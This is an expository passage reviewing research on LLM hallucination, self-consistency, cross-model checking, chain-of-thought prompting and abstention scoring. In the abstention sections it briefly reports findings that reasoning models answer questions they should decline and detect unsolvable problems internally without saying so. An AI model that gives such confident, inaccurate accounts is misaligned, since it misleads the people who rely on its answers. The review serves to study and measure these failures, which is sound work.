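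More samples are unlikely to help. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to estimate how often GPT-4.1 models gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA-Diamond, and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five newer open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. The samples mostly agree on a wrong answer because the model has a stable tendency to give it, so drawing more samples only measures that tendency more precisely.

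Agreement can be even less informative in a weak model. Bahuguna grouped GPQA-Diamond questions by how strongly the samples agreed. In the group with the most agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's majority answer was right more often in its group with the least agreement.

### What a detector is worth on a better model

If inconsistent errors become rarer and repeated ones don't, a detector becomes less useful even if it still catches the same share of inconsistent errors. In the following made-up example, the detector flags 80% of inconsistent errors, no repeated errors and 10% of right answers.

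| Per 1,000 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent errors | 300 | 100 |
| Repeated errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Share of all errors flagged | 60% | 40% |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 80% | 50% |
| Error rate before flagging | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 23% | 14% |

The stronger model's unflagged answers are more reliable, but the detector improves reliability less for that model. It lowers the error rate by 17 percentage points for the weaker model and 6 for the stronger one, and half of its flags on the stronger model's answers are false alarms.

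The overall AUROC also falls, because it averages the values for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each is. With the values for Llama-3.1-8B, it would drop from about 0.78 to 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the mix of errors may have changed little across those models. A direct test would run one detector on the same questions across several generations of models.

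On Ku's LSAT test, the five answers from GPT-5, a strong reasoning model, differed on about 75 questions, including the 18 on which the vote corrected its first answer. Checking the answers to those questions, 7% of the total, would have caught about two-thirds of the errors, but anyone who has five answers can simply take the vote. Voting and detection depend on the same disagreement, so a detector would find few errors that the vote had not already corrected.

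### Long answers

In a long answer, one invented claim can make samples agree on later inventions. If a biography already contains the false claim that its subject studied in Vienna, new samples of the next sentence may agree on a Viennese teacher. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run. Across the four models, follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as claims that began a run (10,900 against 2,858).

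But that ratio fell with model size, from about six to one in the smallest model to just over two to one in the largest. The entropy figures also cover only unsupported claims. A detector could still work if supported claims had even lower entropy, but these averages don't show whether they did.

### A second model as checker

One remedy is to check the answer with a different model, which may not share the first one's repeated mistakes. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second model and trained another classifier on that model's hidden states. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. For Qwen2.5-7B, even a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the second model raised it from 0.83 to 0.85, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.88. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a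 version that needs no trained classifier. The second model reads the answer once, and a low probability for the answer's tokens suggests an error.

Both methods depend on the two models making different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do seems contradictory. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that answer too only 9.6% of the time. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

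The two figures are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If a checker also errs on 20% of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats only 12% of the first model's errors. A checker can therefore catch most errors as long as it answers most questions correctly. It may then be simpler to use the checker's answers, as Ma and Zhang found when a stronger model corrected a weaker one.

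Comparing answers is less likely to expose a hallucination when the two models are equally strong. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Better models make fewer errors, but an equally strong checker is less likely to catch those that remain.

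Ding's small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models points the same way. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA-Diamond questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to ten of those. Based on how often each model chose each letter, we would expect about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to six of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. In some of these matches, the models may have been right and the answer key wrong.

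Using a weaker model as the checker causes a different problem. Kim and colleagues scored models using another model's answers as the answer key. This method overrated less accurate models, because it counted errors they shared with the reference model as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it counted their right answers as wrong when the reference model had made a mistake. A weak checker would therefore wrongly flag a stronger model's correct answers on the questions where the stronger model is most useful.

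A reliable outside source avoids shared errors altogether. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. But a detector that needs a reference text can't check claims when none is available, and Manakul and colleagues designed their detector to work without one.

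## Do step-by-step prompts still help?

Asking a model to reason step by step was once among the most effective fixes, but it changes little in models that already reason before they answer. The record of its effects is unusually complete because anyone can test the prompt, even on commercial models.

### The first results, by size

In 2022, people usually prompted a base model with a few questions and their answers, followed by the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a written solution to each of eight examples, so that the model would write a chain of thought before its answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding.

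| Model | Answers only | Chain of thought | Points gained | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 | – |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 3% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 8% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 | – |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 31.3 | 37% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 | – |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 20.3 | 22% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 | 48% |

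The gain from a chain of thought grew with model size in all three families. The smallest models in the table did slightly worse with one, and Wei and colleagues found that small models' reasoning was fluent but illogical. They concluded that the method starts to work at about 100 billion parameters. This threshold is rough, since PaLM 62B gained 20 points and the larger LaMDA 137B gained 8.

The problems also had to be hard enough for a chain of thought to help. On one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without one. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

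Wei and colleagues also ran controls that many later fixes lacked. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% with answers only and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 5.4% when it wrote just an equation before the answer, and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, so extra tokens alone don't help. It scored 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer, which suggests that the examples weren't simply bringing out relevant knowledge. The benefit came from writing the steps before the answer.

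### One sentence instead of eight examples

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model continued from there with its reasoning. The researchers then added that reasoning to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and the model completed it. The table shows the effect on MultiArith for versions of GPT-3. The last three presumably have 175 billion parameters each.

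| Version of GPT-3 | Question only | With the sentence | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 6.7B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Base, 175B | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| First instruction-tuned version | 8.0 | 47.8 | 39.8 |
| Second instruction-tuned version | 17.7 | 78.7 | 61.0 |

Among the large versions, the gain from step-by-step prompts was two and a half times as big after the first round of instruction tuning and almost four times as big after the second. By contrast, post-training shrank the gain from contrastive decoding, which has to overrule a confident model's preferred token. A prompt gives the model an instruction, and instruction tuning makes models better at following instructions.

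The model size at which step-by-step prompting began to work also depended on the form of the prompt. On GSM8K, the one-sentence prompt raised PaLM 62B's score by only 3.5 points, from 7.0% to 10.5%, while worked examples raised it by 20 points. PaLM 540B rose from 12.5% to 43.0% with the one-sentence prompt alone.

The wording mattered a great deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on the second instruction-tuned version. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, about 21 points less than the full sentence. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the 17.7% for the question alone.

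Even then, the sentence didn't help on every task. It lowered the same model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model's reasoning sometimes ended in several answers instead of one.

### Mathematics, logic and little else

Two years later, in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) showed that this uneven benefit was general. They found 110 papers from three 2024 conferences that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 experiments. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

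Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and little or no change on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Writing out steps mainly helped models calculate, but they did better still when they only wrote the problem as a formal plan and an outside program solved it. This fits Ma and Zhang's finding that running code corrected wrong majority votes when more reasoning did not.

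These limits matter for hallucination too, since Zhao and colleagues found that even reasoning models gained little on factual questions from longer reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues got the direct answers in this comparison by telling models to answer immediately, so they measured the value of writing out steps rather than the value of asking for them. The two values were nearly the same in 2022, when models seldom wrote steps unless asked. By 2024 they differed, because systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote a chain of thought by default when given a reasoning problem.

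### Reasoning becomes the default

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) shows an early sign of the change. It tested models on trick questions that tempt people to answer too quickly. ChatGPT models often wrote out their reasoning without being asked, and did much better than earlier models. They still solved most of the questions when told to give the shortest possible answer, so they often didn't need the written steps for these questions either.

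Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of the step-by-step request itself in the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked eight models each GPQA-Diamond question 25 times in each of three conditions. The prompt either told the model to answer directly without explanation, told it to "Think step by step," or gave no instruction about how to answer.

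Five of the models were not reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini Pro 1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Asking for steps instead of a direct answer raised each model's average accuracy. The smallest gain was 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, and the largest was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Responses took 35% to 600% longer, adding about 5 to 15 seconds.

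Three of the five models also became less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in all 25 trials, and by this measure Gemini Pro 1.5 lost 17.2 points, or 34 questions. Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o didn't change significantly.

The average can rise while perfect scores fall. Suppose a model answering 100 questions directly gets 40 right every time and 60 wrong every time. With written steps, it gets each of the 40 right 95% of the time and each of the 60 right 20% of the time.

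| | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Questions right in at least 13 of 25 trials | 40 | about 40 |
| Questions right in all 25 trials | 40 | about 11 |

The last figure is low because a 5% chance of error in each trial leaves only a 28% chance of 25 right answers in a row (0.95²⁵). Perfect consistency is a harsh standard for someone who asks a question once, but reasonable for a business that processes the same kind of request thousands of times. Voting could correct occasional errors, but it would use many more tokens.

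The other three models were reasoning models, and the step-by-step request helped them much less. Compared with a request for a direct answer, it raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini answered correctly in all 25 trials also fell by 26. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds. Wording had mattered a great deal for GPT-3, but Meincke and colleagues found negligible differences between versions of the step-by-step prompt.

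When given no instruction about whether to reason, many of the models wrote a short chain of thought anyway. Meincke and colleagues report that asking those models for one had little effect. This suggests that much of the gain over direct answers came from allowing the models to reason rather than asking them to. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the condition without a reasoning instruction also left out an instruction about the format of the answer.

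A step-by-step prompt can stop helping even when writing out the steps is still useful. If the model writes them out with or without the prompt, both scores include the benefit, so the prompt's gain is close to zero however valuable the steps are. To measure that value, researchers have to stop the model from reasoning. Althoubi did this with Qwen3 and found that its answers were much more accurate with reasoning on. The prompt therefore lost its effect largely because later training, much of it reinforcement learning, taught models to reason step by step without being asked.

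### Medprompt, part by part

Medprompt, a more elaborate prompting method from Microsoft, shows that some parts of a fix can stay useful longer than others. For each medical question, it finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt as examples, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. The model then reasons step by step. Medprompt repeats this several times with the answer options in a different order and chooses the most common answer.

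*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared Medprompt with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams, GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt, which removed about half of its errors. Some of that gain may come from a newer model version, since the results table lists the Medprompt score under GPT-4 Turbo. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0%.

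Familiarity with the test doesn't seem to explain o1-preview's lead. On 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, it scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. But GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt did better on the clinical knowledge section of MMLU, scoring 95.8% to o1-preview's 93.6%.

Nori and colleagues then tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview, running each three times. Worked examples, which supply reasoning to imitate, had become harmful on average across the benchmarks, and using five of them significantly lowered the model's MedQA score. A more detailed task description helped slightly. Voting, which averages out random errors, still helped on every benchmark, as it did for the reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested.

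### The "prompting inversion"

Prompts that tell a model how to reason may also stop helping sooner than prompts that just ask it to reason. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K: the bare question, the question with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt called Sculpting. Sculpting told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the information in the problem and avoid common sense. The table shows accuracy.

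| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5 a prompting inversion and argues that rules protecting a weaker model from mistakes make a stronger one too literal. In one example, GPT-5 with the Sculpting prompt did not assume that lemonade sold "at the same price" cost the same per cup.

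The plain step-by-step prompt held up better than the paper's title suggests. Its gain fell from 5 points on the two older models to 2.4 on GPT-5's full test, but GPT-5 had less room to improve. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain stayed about the same, at 36% and 42% on the older models and 39% on GPT-5.

However, Sculpting beat the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o by only four problems out of 100, and Khan ran each problem once. If the two prompts' results differed on only four problems, all four would favour the same prompt by chance one time in eight.

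The scoring may also have favoured some prompts. A program looked for the label "Final Answer:", which only Sculpting required, or a mathematical box around the answer. If it found neither, it took the last number in the response, so it would extract 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)". Some of GPT-5's errors with the bare question could be such misreadings, which would exaggerate the step-by-step prompt's gain.

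In one example, Khan also wrongly marks GPT-4o's answer of 17 as an error for the next number in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so 17 is correct. The label on the GPT-5 model includes a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. It is plausible that detailed rules can hold back a strong model, and Nori and colleagues' result with worked examples gives the idea some support, but Khan's study alone is weak evidence for it.

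### Repeating the prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested sending the whole prompt twice, a fix with a clearer mechanism. When a language model processes a token, it can use only the tokens that came earlier. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. In the second copy, the options come after a full copy of the prompt, so the model can use the question when it processes them.

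They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on seven benchmarks, and gave the multiple-choice questions in two orders. When the models were told not to reason, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of the 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly harmed none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only about three or four improvements. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so length alone isn't the cause.

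When Leviathan and colleagues told the same models to think step by step, repeating the prompt mostly stopped helping. It improved 5 of 28 combinations, harmed one and made no significant difference to the other 22. They expected this because a chain of thought often begins by restating the question, and that restatement, like a second copy of the prompt, comes after the whole prompt. They note that models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the request, but they didn't test repetition on such models with built-in reasoning.

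Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough to improve performance. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated just the question in tests of reading comprehension and factual questions, and found no gain or loss. When the passage appears only once, the model can't process it again in light of the question.

Prompt repetition still helps when someone wants a fast answer without reasoning, because it doesn't lengthen the output and rarely adds a noticeable delay. A fix that reasoning makes redundant can therefore still be useful when people turn reasoning off to save time or money.

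### Tasks on which reasoning does harm

Reasoning by default is a disadvantage on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks among psychology experiments in which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one, artificial grammar learning, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judges whether a new string follows them too. Guessing scores 50%, and the last column shows how much of its lead over guessing each model lost.

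| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | 56% |

GPT-4o lost the most points, mainly because it started furthest above guessing. Llama 3.1 8B lost only two points, but that was more than half of its small lead over guessing. The harm therefore affected both weaker and stronger models.

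On a subset of 440 problems, o1-preview scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. This gap is the largest in the study, but it is also the hardest to interpret because Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning and so compared two different models.

A chain of thought also lowered accuracy in all six models tested on recognising a face among similar ones, a task that is hard to do in words. It made learning up to 331% slower when models had to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions. Results were mixed on three other tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. For example, models generally got better at spotting logical contradictions, possibly because they contain more knowledge of formal logic than the people in the original experiments had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the comparison with people helps to identify tasks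 where a chain of thought may reduce performance but can't predict every result.

Later work finds similarly mixed results in models with built-in reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, but hurt on some questions about physics and ambiguous phrasing where the first answer had been right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long reasoning to failure on questions about what other people know or believe. The length itself probably caused some of these failures, because limiting it reduced them. Without that result, the link could just mean that models write more about harder questions.

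The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, so it may change with scale. If so, a prompt that asks for more reasoning is more likely to push a strong model than a weak one past its best length.

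### From a sentence to a setting

OpenAI changed its prompting advice when reasoning models arrived. Nori and colleagues report that OpenAI advised against step-by-step prompts for o1, calling them unnecessary, and warned that too much added context could lower performance. According to *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025), the company's later guidance for GPT-5 favours short, direct instructions.

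Users can now often control the amount of reasoning directly with a setting, such as Qwen3's reasoning switch or o4-mini's effort levels. Like step-by-step prompts, these settings change how much the model writes before it answers, and they also do little for factual recall.

The wording of a request can also affect which model answers it. According to OpenAI's description of GPT-5, a router sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and a phrase such as "think hard about this" can influence the choice. Someone who tests that phrase through the router may be comparing two models instead of two prompts.

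Prompt wording is also an unreliable way to stop a model from reasoning. The survey reports that reasoning models sometimes ignore an instruction to answer directly, and may discard a correct answer given in the prompt and start reasoning again. For tasks where reasoning can hurt performance, such as the artificial grammar, turning reasoning off in the settings or lowering the effort level is likely to work better than a request in the prompt.

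## Do prompts still reduce hallucination?

Step-by-step prompts lost most of their effect because newer models reason without being asked. Prompts against hallucination have a different limit, since no wording can supply a fact that the weights don't contain. But a prompt can change whether the model guesses. People have tried three kinds of instruction: telling the model it may say "I don't know", stating a penalty for wrong answers, and asking the model to check its draft.

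To judge these prompts, we have to count abstentions (replies in which the model declines to answer) separately from wrong answers. A model gives more right answers when it knows more, whereas guessing less turns some of its wrong answers, and usually a few right ones, into abstentions.

### When a guess pays

On most tests a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. They argue that such scores reward developers for building models that guess. They propose deducting points for errors and stating the scoring rule in the prompt, along with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points.

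If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or +0.2, so the model should answer. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so the model should abstain. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so guessing is always worthwhile, as on an ordinary test.

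Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. If it isn't stated, a heavier penalty for wrong answers favors models that answer less often. A model that is given the threshold can adjust how often it answers, so a single model could be best at every threshold.

### Frontier models under a stated penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the rule on four reasoning models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their prompt gave partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors, but the best choice is the same under both scoring methods. The table shows average scores at t = 0.5, where each error cancels one right answer.

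| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | +0.13 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | +0.07 |

Stating the rule raised all four models' scores, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at t = 0.75 means fewer than three-quarters of the answers the model gave were right. The scores don't distinguish between two explanations: the models overestimate their own accuracy, or they apply the threshold too loosely.

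An instruction can also make a model guess more. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed never to abstain. Without that instruction, it declined to answer about a third of the questions, and some of its guesses on those were right. Its knowledge hadn't changed, so looking only at accuracy could be misleading.

### The threshold or the wording?

A model may abstain more under such a rule just because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the number in the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in open-weight models, mainly 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only Kalai and colleagues' rule, while others added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

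| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 59 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 37 | 97 | 98 |

The extra line made the models abstain far more often, but the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the 12 checkpoints abstained slightly less when the threshold was stricter. With it, they abstained so often at t = 0.5 that there was little room for an increase. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did have plenty of room, but their abstention rates rose by only about three points.

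Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold value did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain without a stated threshold produced a rate of 55%.

If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. The stated threshold might have changed how sure the model was, but that would be a strange way to follow an instruction.

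Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was right, so the model didn't have to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so it could partly follow the threshold when the prompt gave the probability, but it barely followed it when it had to judge its own answers.

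The extra line reduced hallucination, but it also greatly reduced the number of right answers. Moon's published averages imply that, out of 100 questions, the checkpoints got about 47 right when told never to abstain, but gave only about 6 right answers and 1 wrong one with the line and t = 0.5. That may be acceptable to someone who can't tolerate errors. But an error loses only one point at this threshold, so the models abstained on far too many questions they could have answered correctly.

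Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked the model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, read the probability it gave to "yes", and used questions with known answers to convert that probability into a realistic chance of being right. A program then released only answers whose chance was above the threshold. At t = 0.5, this gave about 32 right answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions, for a net score of 18 instead of 5.

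The conversion has to be fitted on suitable questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the results at t = 0.75 were worse than abstaining on every question. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial reasoning models no longer provide.

Larger models seem to follow thresholds better, though the evidence is patchy. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to a stated probability. On a subset of a cleaned-up SimpleQA, none of the four small models Moon tested abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75, while the frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose.

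Even for larger models, a prompt that works on one may fail on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the prompt demanded complete certainty, and the main experiment used the best one. Choosing the best prompt is reasonable for studying how confidence works, but a user who tried a single wording could conclude that the model can't abstain.

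### Model size and reasoning training

The tests described so far used questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, because nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, or it leaves out necessary details. In tests of 20 models on 20 datasets, larger models were hardly better at abstaining.

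Training models to reason made abstention worse by an average of 24%. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that longer reasoning led several models to attempt factual questions they had previously declined. A likely cause is that reinforcement learning usually rewards correct final answers and seldom includes problems that the model should decline to answer.

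*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. If this is right, the model already has the information it needs to abstain, and a prompt can counteract its habit of producing an answer.

A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) increased abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, but it didn't fix what they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), found that instructions to abstain helped powerful models more than small ones. These findings are compatible, because larger models may be no better at abstaining unprompted but gain more from a prompt because they follow instructions better.

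### Asking a model to check its answer

Asking a model to review its draft might lead it to correct mistakes as well as abstain. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models of the time often did worse on reasoning problems after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback, and tended to replace right answers with wrong ones.

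A review can become harmful as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to damage. If a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, it lowers accuracy once the model already gets more than about 86% of answers right.

| Accuracy before | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 2.5 points | 62.5% |
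| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.75 points | 91.75% |

The same reviewer raises the weak model's accuracy and lowers the strong model's, because the strong model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the reviewer can wrongly change. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 86%. A stronger model may also be a better reviewer, which would raise that point.

In chain-of-verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023), the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them separately, and revises the draft. Some versions hide the draft while the model answers these questions, so it can't simply copy its earlier mistake. The method reduced hallucinations in lists and biographies written by LLaMA-65B. We can't expect it to catch errors that the model repeats whenever it is asked, which checks based on agreement between answers also miss.

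For newer models, the best evidence comes from a simpler check in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The program used the first answer if they were and recorded an abstention if they weren't. The table shows percentages without and with the check for prompts that stated no scoring rule. The percentages for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

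| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained often. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. All four models would drop on an ordinary leaderboard, but they improve when each error carries a one-point penalty. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one.

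When the prompt told the models never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues had each model pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. Almost all of the benefit of checking therefore came from guessing less rather than from finding more right answers.

### Does scale remove the problem?

Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that making a model larger won't by itself stop it from hallucinating. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. In a simplified setting, they prove that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

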